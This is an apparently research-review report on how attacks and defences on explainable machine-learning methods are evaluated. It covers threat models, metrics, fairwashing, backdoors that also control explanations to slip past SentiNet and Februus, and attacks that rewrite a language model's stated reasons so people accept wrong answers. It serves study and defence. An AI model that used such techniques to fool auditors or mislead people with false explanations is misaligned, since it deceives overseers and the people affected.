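# Standards for Evaluating Attacks and Defences on Explainable Machine Learning Models

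## What is an attack on an explanation?

Explainable machine learning studies the reasons for a model's predictions. A loan applicant rejected by a bank's model may want to know which entries on the form counted against them, and a doctor may want to see which part of a scan led a model to classify it as malignant. An explanation method is a procedure that produces such a reason. Researchers call a method post-hoc if it works on an already trained model, and attackers most often target post-hoc methods.

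An attack on an explanation is a deliberate change to the input, the training data, the model or the system around it that makes the explanation mislead its reader. The explanation can mislead either because it has changed or because it should have changed and has not. People act on the reasons an explanation gives, so an attacker who controls those reasons can influence what people do even if the prediction stays the same.

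A related literature studies how explanations leak information. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (2026) reviews 25 studies in which attackers used explanations to copy a model, reconstruct data or find out whether a given record was in the training set. These attacks use explanations but don't target them, and they need their own measures of success.

### Notation and kinds of explanation

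This report uses the notation of *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023), a survey of the field. The model is f, the input is x and the prediction is f(x). The explanation is g(f, x) because it depends on both the model and the input. A local explanation explains a single prediction, while a global explanation describes how the model behaves across a whole dataset. Most attacks concern local explanations.

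Suppose a loan application x has four entries: income, existing debt, time in current job and postcode. The model rejects it. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021), in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, sort explanations by the form in which they reach the reader, and the same rejection could come with any of these:

- A feature attribution gives each entry a score for its importance to the prediction, say 0.60 for existing debt, 0.25 for income, 0.10 for time in job and 0.05 for postcode.
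- A prototype explanation justifies the rejection by likeness. It shows one or more typical rejected applications that this one resembles.
- A rule is a condition that a person can check, such as "if debt exceeds half of yearly income, reject".
- A counterfactual names a change that would have brought a different result: with 5,000 less debt, the application would have passed.

Attackers have targeted feature attributions far more than other kinds of explanation, and four ways of computing them come up often. A gradient map scores each feature by how strongly the model's output would respond to a tiny change in it. Grad-CAM, made for image networks, takes the activation maps of a late layer, weights each one by its average gradient for the class in question, and adds them up into a coarse heatmap. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, runs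 the model on many altered copies of the input, fits a simple model to the outputs, and uses the simple model's weights as scores. SHAP divides the prediction, measured from a baseline, among the features using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players.

Gradient maps and Grad-CAM require access to the model's internals, while LIME and SHAP are model-agnostic because they need only its outputs. However, LIME and SHAP rely on altered copies of the input that may look nothing like real data. The methods therefore have different weak points. A gradient map can change because the model's slope changes sharply between two nearly identical inputs, while LIME can go wrong if someone builds a model that gives fair results on the altered copies but unfair ones on real applicants. Building such a model is a form of fairwashing, which means making an unfair model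 look fair through misleading explanations.

### Three attacks on one loan application

Ordinary adversarial examples came before attacks on explanations and target only the model's prediction. An attacker changes an input x to x′ in a way that people do not notice and that leaves the true class the same, but the model's prediction changes, so f(x′) ≠ f(x). On the loan form, a small adjustment to the stated income might turn a rejection into an approval, although the applicant is no more likely to repay.

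Once the reader also sees g(f, x), the attacker can alter or preserve each of the two outputs. *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments* (Noppel and Wressnegger, 2024) derives three types of attack from this. (SoK is short for "systematisation of knowledge", a kind of review paper in computer security.) The numbers in the table are invented; ≈ means close enough to pass as the same, and ≠ means visibly different.

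| | Condition | Decision | Debt | Income | Time in job | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original application | – | reject | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Prediction-preserving attack | f(x′) ≈ f(x) and g(f, x′) ≠ g(f, x) | reject | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Explanation-preserving attack | f(x′) ≠ f(x) and g(f, x′) ≈ g(f, x) | approve | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Dual attack | f(x′) ≠ f(x) and g(f, x′) ≠ g(f, x) | approve | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

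A prediction-preserving attack changes the explanation but not the prediction. Suppose a lender's model rejects a loan applicant whose file still lists a debt they have repaid. If the original explanation scores that debt highest, the applicant can find the mistake and contest the decision. To avoid disputes, someone at the lender slightly changes the entries in the file so that time in job scores highest. The model still rejects the applicant, who waits a year to build up time in the job instead of contesting the decision.

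In an explanation-preserving attack, the prediction changes but the explanation still looks normal. The attacker might be a broker who wants the loan approved. A loan officer who checks the scores for anything odd finds debt ranked first and income second, as usual, and lets the approval through. The motive is clearest with backdoors, where an attacker has trained a model to respond to a secret pattern in the input. Feature attributions tend to highlight that pattern, and some defences search for this. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, Noppel (2026) bypassed two of these defences, SentiNet and Februus, with backdoors that also control the explanation.

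Attackers can also do this with small input changes. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) describes an attack that forces the prediction to a chosen class while keeping the explanation aligned with the original explanation. In this report's terms, that is an explanation-preserving attack. In tests on four benchmark datasets, the attacker could still choose the prediction under this constraint. A stable, plausible explanation therefore gives an auditor only weak evidence that a decision is sound.

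How well an explanation can still fit after the prediction changes depends on its form. The scores in the table are unsigned. They show how much each entry mattered but not whether it counted for or against the applicant, so the same scores can accompany a rejection or an approval. Signed scores would be harder to reconcile with both outcomes. A counterfactual such as "with 5,000 less debt, the application would have passed" makes no sense once the application has passed.

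A dual attack changes both the prediction and the explanation. The broker gets the approval and a new explanation for it, a solid income, which the loan officer is likely to accept. Baniecki and Biecek list the backdoor version as a "red herring", since the new explanation draws attention away from the changed prediction.

The remaining case is f(x′) ≈ f(x) and g(f, x′) ≈ g(f, x), which Noppel and Wressnegger do not count as an attack. The application is still rejected, debt still has a score of about 0.60, and nobody who reads the output will believe or do anything different. Preserving both outputs can still help an attacker. A backdoored model has to give normal predictions and explanations on ordinary inputs, or its owner would notice. The attack takes place only when the secret pattern appears and at least one output changes. Noppel adds an explanation-only attack, in which the attacker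 wants a particular explanation and does not care about the prediction.

The loan form makes the logic easy to follow, but it is not typical of the experiments. Baniecki and Biecek list nine attacks that make small changes to the input, of which seven are on images, one is on text and one is on tabular data. Researchers attacking tabular models have more often manipulated the model or the dataset.

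### The first attack: Ghorbani and colleagues

*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017; published at AAAI in 2019) introduced the first adversarial attack on explanation methods, according to Baniecki and Biecek. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou were concerned about cases such as a doctor using the highlighted part of a pathology image to decide where to take a biopsy. If two images look the same and the model classifies both as malignant, the explanations should not highlight different parts.

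They stated the attack as an optimisation problem. Given a trained network and an image x, find the perturbation δ that maximises

D(g(f, x), g(f, x + δ)), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and f(x + δ) = f(x).

D is some measure of how much two explanations differ. The first constraint limits the change in each pixel value to at most ε, which is meant to keep the change invisible. The second holds the predicted class fixed, so this is a prediction-preserving attack.

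The main experiment used 512 correctly classified images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and three kinds of feature attribution: gradient maps, integrated gradients (which average the gradient along a path from a reference image) and DeepLIFT (which passes scores backwards through the network). A second set of tests used CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller images. As a baseline, Ghorbani and colleagues randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by ε. At ε = 8 (pixel values usually run from 0 to 255), this random noise alone left, on average, less than 30 per cent of the thousand highest-scoring pixels in the top thousand, for all three methods.

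Despite that number, the same noise did not substantially change the overall shape of the maps, so the top thousand pixels can change while the heatmap looks much as before. The deliberate perturbations were far more effective than noise, and their effect was visible. In one photograph that the network correctly classified as a trailer truck, the highlighted area moved to a cloud above the truck. This is a single chosen example with no average reported, because an attack that aims at a particular region needs a new region for every image. Integrated gradients were the hardest of the three to attack, and the small CIFAR-10 images were harder to attack than the ImageNet ones.

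An attack can also target influence functions, which explain a prediction by estimating which training examples affected it most. In one experiment, a network was trained on 1,000 images to tell roses from sunflowers. Across 200 test images, a perturbation of size 8 left an average of only two of the five most influential training images in the top five. In one case, the network's confidence that the image showed a sunflower increased, while pink and red roses replaced the most influential training images.

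The attack works because a gradient map shows the slope of the model's output, and a small perturbation δ can change that slope. The change is about Hδ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. In a linear model H is zero and the slope is the same everywhere, so the attack needs a model whose output curves. Ghorbani and colleagues considered the simplest such model, a weighted sum w·x passed through a nonlinear function, and showed that the relative change in each score is proportional to w·δ. If each feature may change by at most ε, the largest possible value of w·δ is ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. If the weights are equal in size and w has a Euclidean length of 1, that sum is the square root of the number of features, which is 2 for the loan form and about 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Many tiny changes add up, which fits the finding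 that larger images were easier to attack.

In the simple model, all scores grow or shrink by the same factor, so their order never changes, and the perturbation that most changes the explanation also most changes the prediction. In deeper networks, the order can change and the two perturbations can differ. Ghorbani and colleagues compared the two directions for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and found that the direction to which the explanation is most sensitive can be orthogonal to the one to which the prediction is most sensitive. This allows an attack to change the explanation while preserving the prediction.

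A gradient map is meant to show the model's sensitivity at one particular input, and it does so correctly both before and after the input is perturbed. On this view, the attacked explanation is accurate, but the network is fragile because its sensitivity differs so much between two images that look identical. The reader's mistake is to assume that the explanation also holds for every image that looks the same. Fairwashing needs a different remedy because the explanation misrepresents the model itself.

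The problem also affects networks newer than those of 2017. *eXIAA* (Pesce and Wei, 2025) attacked gradient maps, integrated gradients and a DeepLIFT variant of SHAP on two ImageNet models, ResNet-18 and the newer vision transformer ViT-B16. The attack changed the explanations dramatically in a single step while keeping the predicted class the same. It required only the model's predictions and explanations, not its weights, which is much less access than earlier attacks needed.

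### What a defence is

A defence is anything that makes such attacks harder to carry out or easier to notice. Developers can change the training, for instance by penalising a network when small changes to its input change its explanations. They can change the explanation method, as Rieger and Hansen did when they averaged the scores of several methods, reasoning that an attacker usually targets only one. Or they can screen inputs for signs of tampering while the system is in use. Noppel and Wressnegger found far fewer defences for explanations than for predictions, and it is not obvious that defences built for predictions also work for explanations.

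## Why are published results so hard to compare?

Suppose the bank in the loan example is choosing between two explanation methods and wants the one that is harder to attack. It can rarely tell from published research which one that is. Researchers may have attacked one method only on photographs and the other only on tables of numbers. Even if they tested both on loan data, they probably made different assumptions about the attacker and measured success on different scales.

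### Twenty-three attacks and twenty-one defences

Baniecki and Biecek's survey allows some of these differences to be counted. Its table of attacks has 25 rows, each listing the data, model and explanation method involved. Two rows are privacy attacks, which leaves 23 attacks on explanations.

| | Number of attacks (23 in all) |
|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | a single input 9; the model 6; the dataset behind the explanation 4; model and data together 3; the explanation itself 1 |
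| Data | images 11; tabular 9; images and tabular 2; text 1 |
| Model | neural networks only 14; not limited to neural networks 9 |
| Explanation | local only 18; global, or both 5 |

ImageNet is the closest the field has to a shared dataset. Baniecki and Biecek write that it recurs in 8 of 11 image studies, although their table lists it in 9 of the 11 rows that use only images. Tabular studies use more varied data. Credit data appear in at least five of the eleven attacks that use tables, and other datasets cover bail decisions, heart disease, malware and apartment prices.

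Results on the same dataset may still not be comparable. Subramanya et al. and Heo et al. both attacked Grad-CAM on ImageNet, using VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks. But Subramanya et al. changed the image, which anyone who submits an image could do, while Heo et al. changed the model's weights, which requires control of the model. A hospital therefore couldn't decide which attack to worry about more by comparing their success rates.

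The table of defences has 21 rows. For brevity, Baniecki and Biecek linked each defence to at most two attacks, so a defence may work against more. Three rows have no link, and one of these is a user study rather than an algorithm. The links still show where researchers have concentrated. Only 7 of the 23 attacks are linked to a defence, and 16 of the 18 linked defences address at least one of three attacks: the 2017 attack by Ghorbani and colleagues, a 2019 attack on image explanations by Dombrowski and colleagues, and a 2020 attack by Slack and colleagues, who built a model that hides its bias from LIME and SHAP.

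Baniecki and Biecek found no clear defence against backdoors, data poisoning, attacks on explanations of language models, or attacks on concept-based explanations, which relate a prediction to something a person would recognise, such as stripes for "zebra". Some of these gaps would matter to the bank, because three of the four attacks that tamper with the dataset behind the explanation target global explanations of tabular models, which a bank might show a regulator.

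A later survey, *A View on Vulnerabilites* by Pachl, Langer and colleagues, found much the same imbalance across many more papers. It reviewed over 70 publications up to March 2024 and extended Baniecki and Biecek's tables. It lists more than a dozen attacks that alter an image to mislead a gradient-type explanation, but only one study of attacks on explanations for graph data and one for audio.

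### Five papers from 2025 and 2026

Both surveys are more than two years behind the research, and newer work may have converged since. The five newer papers discussed here are not a representative sample, but they cover images, tabular data, attacks and a defence.

Pesce and Wei attack image explanations by blending in a few high-scoring pixels from a picture of the class the model ranks second. Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, attack CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Their attack, X-Shift, moves the highlighted area of a heatmap to something irrelevant, for instance from a bench to the ground. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, measure how far SHAP scores move when someone attacks the predictions of classifiers that detect phishing links and network intrusions. Mia and Pritom (2025), in *Explainable but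 Vulnerable*, test six published attacks on security data. Wang, Nayyem and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability-Guided Defense*, propose a defence that uses LIME during training to find features the model should not rely on.

| | Pesce and Wei | Babadi and Karimipour | Rajhans and Khawarev | Mia and Pritom | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | ImageNet, some CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, MS-COCO, Flickr30k | four tabular security datasets | phishing, malware, intrusion, fraudulent websites | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, corrupted CIFAR-10 |
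| Model | ResNet-18, ViT-B16 | three versions of CLIP | small neural network, random forest, XGBoost | several types | convolutional networks |
| Explanation method | gradient maps, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT SHAP | similarity between image patches and a text | SHAP | SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients | LIME |
| Attacker access | predictions and explanations | gradients | gradients for the neural network, outputs for the other two | differs by attack | gradients, for the attack used in training |
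| Main measure | percentage change in scores | overlap of the top-scoring patches | Explainability Stability Index | differs by attack | robustness of predictions |
| User considered | clinician | radiologist | security analyst | security analyst | none in particular |
| Code | promised on acceptance | no mention in abstract | released | no mention in abstract | no mention in abstract |

No two columns have the same combination of data, model, explanation method and measure. The experiments also barely involve users. Pesce and Wei motivate their work with a clinician, Babadi and Karimipour with a radiologist, and Rajhans and Khawarev with an analyst, but none of these users takes part.

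Published results are hard to compare partly because papers use the same terms differently. Pesce and Wei call their attack black-box, although the attacker must be able to obtain explanations as well as predictions. Babadi and Karimipour call theirs grey-box, although it relies on gradients, which come from inside the model. According to the 2026 review *SoK*, "black-box" in privacy research can mean anything from a service that returns only a label to one that returns the full gradient. "Robustness" also has several definitions.

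"Defence" has more than one meaning. Wang and colleagues use LIME to make a model's predictions harder to attack, but their method is not designed to stop someone from manipulating LIME. Rieger and Hansen set out to protect the explanation itself, so the two sets of results measure different things. "Robust" can also mean less than a reader might expect. *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (2026) reports more stable explanations than LIME's under one kind of perturbation, and adds that this does not establish robustness against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence.

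All this would matter less if different set-ups tended to give the same answer. Rajhans and Khawarev have good evidence that they don't. They compared two common models for tabular data, random forest and XGBoost, both of which combine many decision trees. Their Robustness Index is the model's accuracy under attack, averaged over perturbation sizes from zero up to 0.3 standard deviations per feature, so a higher number is better. On the phishing data they obtained these values:

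| | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| ZOO attack | 0.915 | 0.980 |
| Square Attack | 0.793 | 0.362 |

The choice of attack can reverse the ranking of models. Both rows of the table use the same data, models and measure, but XGBoost looks like the safer choice under ZOO and far worse under Square Attack. ZOO estimates the model's slope by making tiny changes to the input. XGBoost's output is flat almost everywhere and jumps at certain thresholds, so these changes usually don't affect it and ZOO gets no useful estimate. Square Attack doesn't need the slope because it tries random changes and keeps those that help.

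The same paper found a reversal in explanations as well as predictions. For each perturbation size, Rajhans and Khawarev calculate the average change in SHAP scores and divide it by the change at the largest size. They average these ratios and subtract the result from 1 to get the Explainability Stability Index, on which a higher number means a more stable explanation. On a dataset of encrypted network traffic, the random forest scored 0.140 and XGBoost 0.056 under ZOO. Under Square Attack, the random forest scored 0.093 and XGBoost 0.176.

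Yet XGBoost's SHAP scores had moved about ten times as far as the random forest's in that second test. Because the index divides each model's movement by its own maximum, a model scores well if its explanations drift gradually, however far they drift. The raw movements aren't directly comparable either, since SHAP values are in log-odds for XGBoost and in probabilities for the random forest. Rajhans and Khawarev point out both problems and advise against using the index to compare magnitudes across models, but a reader who saw only the index values in an abstract would miss this warning.

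### Why two ImageNet results cannot be ranked

The attacks by Pesce and Wei and by Babadi and Karimipour look like the best candidates for a direct comparison. Both change an image and try to keep the model's prediction the same. Both use ImageNet and include a network with the ViT-B/16 architecture.

Pesce and Wei changed the DeepLIFT SHAP explanation of this network by 109 per cent at one of their middle settings. Babadi and Karimipour report an overlap of 0.487. We can't tell from these two figures which attack is stronger, because one measures change and the other measures overlap.

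Pesce and Wei's percentage is the total absolute change in the scores divided by the total size of the original scores. Babadi and Karimipour take the highest-scoring patches before and after the attack, count the patches that are in both sets, and divide by the number that are in either. The result is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they share no patches.

In the loan application, two attacks can change the scores by the same total but produce different overlaps. The original scores add up to 1. If an attacker swaps the scores for debt (0.60) and time in job (0.10), each changes by 0.50, so the total change is 1.00, or 100 per cent. The top two entries change from debt and income to time in job and income. Only one of these three entries is in both sets, so the overlap is 0.33. If the attacker instead doubles all four scores, the total change is again 100 per cent, but the ranking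 stays the same and the overlap is 1. Pesce and Wei's 109 per cent could therefore go with a large overlap or a small one.

If both sets of top patches are the same size, the overlap of 0.487 means that about 65 per cent of the original patches are still there, though it is easy to misread as half. In the experiments by Ghorbani and colleagues, random noise left less than 30 per cent of the top thousand pixels in place. These figures do not show that random noise in 2017 did more damage than a deliberate attack in 2026, because a ranking of individual pixels is much easier to disturb than a ranking of larger patches, and the networks and perturbation sizes also differed.

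Converting one measure into the other still wouldn't make the results comparable. Pesce and Wei's network learned to sort images into ImageNet's classes, while CLIP learned to match images with captions, so the models are quite different even though both are called ViT-B/16. The attacks also have different goals. Pesce and Wei try to change the explanation as much as possible in any direction, while Babadi and Karimipour try to make it point to a particular concept, which is harder and may require less overall change. The two attacks also have no common limit on how much they may alter the image.

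Papers also differ in the baseline they compare an attack against. Pesce and Wei used random noise, which changed the same explanation by 56 per cent, about half of the headline figure. On the older ResNet-18, with DeepLIFT SHAP and only a few injected pixels, noise changed the explanation more than the attack did (15.1 against 11.5 per cent at the weakest setting). Babadi and Karimipour instead compared X-Shift with two standard attacks on predictions, at a much larger perturbation size. Those attacks also changed the prediction, which supports the point that X-Shift does something different. But they can't replace a noise baseline, because they don't show how much of the 0.487 random noise of the same size would have produced.

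Babadi and Karimipour's results also depend heavily on which dataset and overlap measure they use. The same attack on the same network gives an overlap of 0.487 on ImageNet and 0.841 on Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs. On the largest version of CLIP, the overlap of the top patches is 0.47, but a softer overlap measure that covers the whole heatmap gives 0.98, which means almost no change. They attribute this to the smoothness of CLIP's heatmaps.

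In a test in their appendix, they removed parts of the attack to see which parts mattered. The overlap was 0.82 with only the part that targets the explanation, and 0.72 with only the parts that protect the prediction. By their definition, a lower overlap means a larger change, yet they describe 0.82 as the strongest shift and 0.72 as minimal. If the definition is right, the version that did not target the explanation changed it more. Mistakes like this are easy to make and hard to notice when there are several measures and no agreed way to interpret them.

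A fair comparison would test both attacks on the same network and explanation method, with the same limit on changes to the image, and report both measures alongside a noise baseline. Nobody appears to have done this for these two attacks. *SoK*, the privacy review, had the same problem and compared its studies' assumptions and measures without ranking the attacks.

### Explanations of language models

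Only one of the 23 attacks in Baniecki and Biecek's survey is on text. Sinha and colleagues attacked LIME and integrated gradients on DistilBERT and RoBERTa, language models used to classify film reviews and news articles. The explanation gives each word a score. The attacker changes some words and checks whether the scores shift while the predicted label stays the same, so the attack fits the same definition as an attack on a photograph.

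When a chatbot answers a question and writes out its reasons, there are no scores to compare, and two explanations can give the same reason with few words in common. *When AI Persuades* (2026) instead builds its threat model around the reader. The system's answer is wrong, and the attacker wants people to accept it anyway. The attacker may use prompts, malicious training, or software between the model and the screen that rewrites the explanation. With such software, the attacker can reword the reasons but can't change the model's output. In every scenario, the explanation has to read as valid and suit its context.

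Formally, rewriting the reasons in this way is a prediction-preserving attack, but its success is measured differently. Pesce and Wei count an attack on images as successful when it changes the explanation a lot. Here the attacker succeeds when a person believes a wrong answer, and a small change of tone might achieve that better than a complete rewrite. The result is the rate at which people accept wrong answers, which can't be compared with a percentage change in pixel scores.

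"Attacks on explanations of language models" covers at least two lines of research with different explanations, attackers and measures. X-Shift could count as a third, since CLIP handles both text and images, but X-Shift's explanations are heatmaps and its tests resemble those for image classifiers. A single "language" column in a survey table would hide these differences.

### Is variety a fault?

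There is a reasonable case for evaluating attacks and defences in different ways. An attack is often meant only to show that an explanation method can mislead people, which takes one convincing example and no shared benchmark. Variety also helps researchers find new weaknesses. Slack and colleagues, for instance, exploited the unrealistic inputs that LIME and SHAP rely on. Researchers could easily have missed this if they had settled early on testing small changes to ImageNet photographs. Where researchers have converged, the results are not obviously better. Most of the defences that Baniecki and Biecek's survey links to attacks address the same three attacks, while backdoors and data poisoning have no clear defence.

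This argument works for claims that something is possible, but much less well for claims that one thing is better than another, which are common. Pesce and Wei say that their attack significantly outperforms noise, but their own table contradicts this at the weakest settings on ResNet-18. Any defence paper makes a comparative claim, because it says that an attack is now harder. Such a claim needs the same attacker, limit and measure for at least the things it compares.

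The field's youth also doesn't excuse omissions that would be easy to fix. Researchers can try new datasets and explanation methods and still state exactly what the attacker can see, run a noise baseline, report a second measure and release their code. The field isn't that young any more, either. Rajhans and Khawarev recount that, in research on attacks against predictions, Croce and Hein released a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack in 2020, which exposed inflated claims of robustness across the literature. That was seven years after an influential early paper on such attacks by Biggio and colleagues. Research on attacks against explanations has already had longer, since Ghorbani and colleagues first attacked an explanation nine years ago.

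Baniecki and Biecek have proposed shared software and datasets, but researchers can make some progress without them. Mia and Pritom applied six existing attacks, published between 2020 and 2024, to a single field, which removes one source of variation. The attacks are still hard to compare because one requires access to the model itself, two require samples of its training data, and some target LIME while others target SHAP or integrated gradients. A security team would need to know whether an attacker could plausibly obtain that access or data before it could learn much from the success rates.

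## What must an evaluation say about the attacker?

Readers can judge whether an attack is plausible only if the evaluation states its threat model. The threat model covers what the attacker wants, what they know, what they can change and what they must not disturb.

Noppel and Wressnegger write the threat model as an optimisation problem. In simplified form, the attacker A uses some knowledge K to produce a change that minimises an objective obj, subject to the conditions ω₁, …, ωₙ. The objective is small when the attacker gets the explanation or prediction they want. Some conditions limit the change itself, such as how many pixels it may alter, and others keep the victim from noticing the attack, for example by preserving the model's accuracy. A success rate means little unless the paper states the attacker's knowledge, objective and conditions.

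### What the attacker can change

In his 2026 thesis, Noppel lists four things an attacker might change: the input, the training data, the model, or the whole system that produces predictions and explanations. His 2024 review with Wressnegger listed three, because it treated poisoning the training data as a way of changing the model. Controlling the whole system does not give an attacker every other power, since someone who runs the system can overwrite any output but can't alter training data that another organisation holds.

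An evaluation must specify which data the attacker can change. Baniecki and Biecek distinguish between poisoning a model's training data and biasing the sample used to compute an explanation. SHAP, for example, compares an applicant with a background sample, so whoever picks that sample can influence the scores without changing the model.

The amount of control the attacker has matters too. Noppel describes a student project that tried to plant a backdoor affecting explanations through poisoned training data alone. The attacker had to alter every batch of training images individually. This worked in some settings, but failed if the graphics card or the order of batches changed, so an attacker would need to know the training run in great detail. For an ordinary backdoor that changes only predictions, Noppel only had to add poisoned copies of 1 per cent of the images. Both attackers "can poison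 the training data", but the first is much less realistic.

### Limits on the change

Most attacks on inputs have a limit on the size of the change, and the limit depends on how the researchers measure size. Suppose the bank rescales the four entries on the loan form so that a typical difference between applicants is 1. One attacker shifts all four entries by 0.1, and another shifts a single entry by 0.4. Both make a total change, or L1 norm, of 0.4. The largest single change, or L∞ norm, is 0.1 for the first attacker and 0.4 for the second. If the limit is 0.1 in the L∞ norm, only the first attack is allowed. But if the bank checks all but one entry against documents, only the second is possible.

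An attacker may also control only part of the input, such as a sticker on a road sign. To test how much this matters for explanations, Noppel divided images into quarters, let the attacker change three of them, and tried to make the explanation look like a square. With gradient maps, the explanation matched the square less closely in the untouched quarter (average error 0.199) than in the other three (0.132 to 0.135). The pattern was similar for Grad-CAM. An attack that succeeds when it can change the whole image may therefore do worse with a small patch, especially if the attacker wants to alter the explanation outside the patch.

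Some attackers have to use the same change for every input, such as a fixed pattern printed on a sticker. This is harder than tailoring a change to each image, but much faster once the pattern exists. Noppel reports that tailoring changes for ten images against Grad-CAM took about 90 seconds on a consumer graphics card. An operator might notice such a delay, and an attacker who intercepts live images might not have enough time. An evaluation should therefore report the computing time as well as the size of the change.

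### What must stay intact

An attacker who replaces a model has to avoid making it obviously worse. Noppel and Wressnegger define two versions of this condition. A manipulated model f′ is ε-accurate if its accuracy is at most ε below that of the original model f:

acc(f) − acc(f′) ≤ ε.

The two models are ε-agreeing if they give different predictions for at most a share ε of inputs:

1 − P(f(x) = f′(x)) ≤ ε.

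(Noppel's thesis prints the subtraction for ε-accuracy the other way round, which would let a model pass however much accuracy it lost.)

A model can easily be ε-accurate without being ε-agreeing. Suppose the bank tests both models on 1,000 past applications for which it knows the correct decision:

| | Manipulated model right | Manipulated model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original model right | 800 | 100 |
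| Original model wrong | 100 | 0 |

Both models are right 900 times, so the accuracy is 90 per cent before and after the attack. With ε = 0.05, the manipulated model passes the accuracy test but fails the agreement test, because the two models disagree on 200 applications, or 20 per cent. The bank will miss the problem if it looks only at overall accuracy, but will find it at once if it reruns last month's applications and compares the decisions one by one.

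Agreement between two models is a stricter condition than similar accuracy. If the models disagree on 5 per cent of a set of applications, their accuracy on that set can differ by at most 5 percentage points, because accuracy can change only where the predictions differ.

Noppel considers accuracy the more reasonable condition in most scenarios, because the victim usually has no original model to compare with. Agreement makes sense when the attacker replaces a model that is already in use. For explanations, he prefers the equivalent of agreement, where a manipulated model explains ordinary inputs as a cleanly trained model would. Explanations that matched an expert's view of the right reasons could look suspicious, since ordinary models often don't produce them.

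Both conditions also depend on which inputs the researchers use. Two models can agree on every real applicant but disagree on almost every made-up one, and an owner who wants to deceive an auditor can exploit this difference.

### Untargeted, targeted and semi-targeted aims

The three attack types are defined by whether the attacker preserves or changes each output, but not by what a changed explanation should look like. Noppel and Wressnegger distinguish three aims for the changed explanation. In the loan example, debt originally has the highest score, at 0.60.

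- In an untargeted attack, the new explanation should be as different as possible from the original. Any ranking will do as long as debt no longer dominates.
- In a targeted attack, every explanation should match one fixed target. The lender might want each rejected applicant to see time in job at 0.60 and debt at 0.10.
- In a semi-targeted attack, the target depends on the original explanation. The lender might want to move whatever score postcode has to income and leave the rest alone.

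For a single applicant, a semi-targeted attack is the same as a targeted one. Over many applicants, a targeted attack is easier to detect because it gives everyone the same scores, which someone will eventually notice. A semi-targeted attack can remove only the postcode score, so the explanations still vary as they should.

The attack's aim also determines how to measure success. For an untargeted attack, the researcher reports the distance from the original explanation. For a targeted attack, the researcher reports the distance to the target, along with a baseline, because some targets are closer to begin with. In Noppel's experiments with Grad-CAM, the average distance from an unaltered explanation was 0.286 to the target square and 0.067 to the explanation of another randomly chosen image. A final distance of 0.056 would therefore be a large reduction for the square but a small one for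 the other image's explanation.

### The outsider and the owner

Many papers have in mind an outsider who alters inputs, and others an owner who wants to deceive an auditor. Their threat models have little in common:

| | Outsider | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Example | a broker who wants a loan approved | a lender who hides discrimination |
| Can change | the application | the model, the explanation method and the output |
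| Knows | perhaps only the outputs | the whole model, but perhaps not how the auditor will test it |
| Main limit | the changes must look plausible | the explanations must survive the auditor's checks |
| Must stay intact | whatever the loan officer checks | the decisions the lender wants to make |

An owner may not even need to falsify anything. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a bank that favours one demographic group without justification. The bank could truthfully tell a rejected applicant that they would have got the loan as a member of that group. Instead, it tells them that they would have got it with twice the income, which may also be true but gives them no reason to complain.

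The more the reader can check, the harder the owner has to work. A customer with a single explanation can check very little. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare this customer to someone turned away from a club by a bouncer who discriminates by skin colour but gives another reason that sounds acceptable.

Le Merrer and Trédan prove that one explanation from a remote service can never rule out discrimination. The customer can check that the explanation fits their own details and is consistent with the decision. The service can pass both checks by making its decision with a discriminatory model and then explaining a different model that ignores the forbidden features. This second model only has to give the same decision for this one customer. Such a model always exists, because it could reject that customer's exact combination of permitted features and accept every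 other combination. That would be an odd model to explain, so they also show how to build more natural decision trees for the same purpose.

The deception leaves contradictions that customers could find by comparing their cases. Suppose the bank tells one applicant that it rejects everyone who earns less than 30,000, but approves another who earns 25,000. The explanation was false, but no single customer sees both cases. Le Merrer and Trédan tested a neural network on German credit data and found that even someone who collects several explanations has a low chance of spotting a contradiction in practical settings. An evaluation of this kind of attack therefore has to state how many explanations the reader can collect and whether readers can compare them.

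An auditor may instead get an explanation of the whole model. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) consider a company that expects a fairness audit and presents a simple list of rules as a summary of its complex model. They built a program, LaundryML, that searches for rule lists that are short, match the model's decisions and look fairer than the model. They measure the match by fidelity, the share of cases in which the rules and the model give the same decision. They measure unfairness as the difference in the rate of favourable decisions between two groups.

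They tested this on US census data, where the model predicts who has a high income, and on criminal records from Florida, where it predicts who will reoffend. In both cases they found high-fidelity rule lists that were considerably less unfair than the model.

An explanation can have high fidelity and still make an unfair model look fair. Suppose a bank's model approves 300 of 500 applicants from one group and 200 of 500 from another, a difference of 20 percentage points. A rule list that approves 250 from each group looks fair. It needs to differ from the model on only 100 of the 1,000 applications, so its fidelity can be 90 per cent. Its errors would all favour the second group over the first, but a fidelity score averaged over both groups would not show this.

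An auditor who has the model's real decisions and knows each applicant's group could calculate the 20-point difference without the rules. This kind of fairwashing therefore assumes an auditor who lacks that information or doesn't use it. The threat is still serious because the same rules can mislead more than once. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* that fairwashed explanations also fit people who weren't in the group used to build them, and that the explanations transferred to other models.

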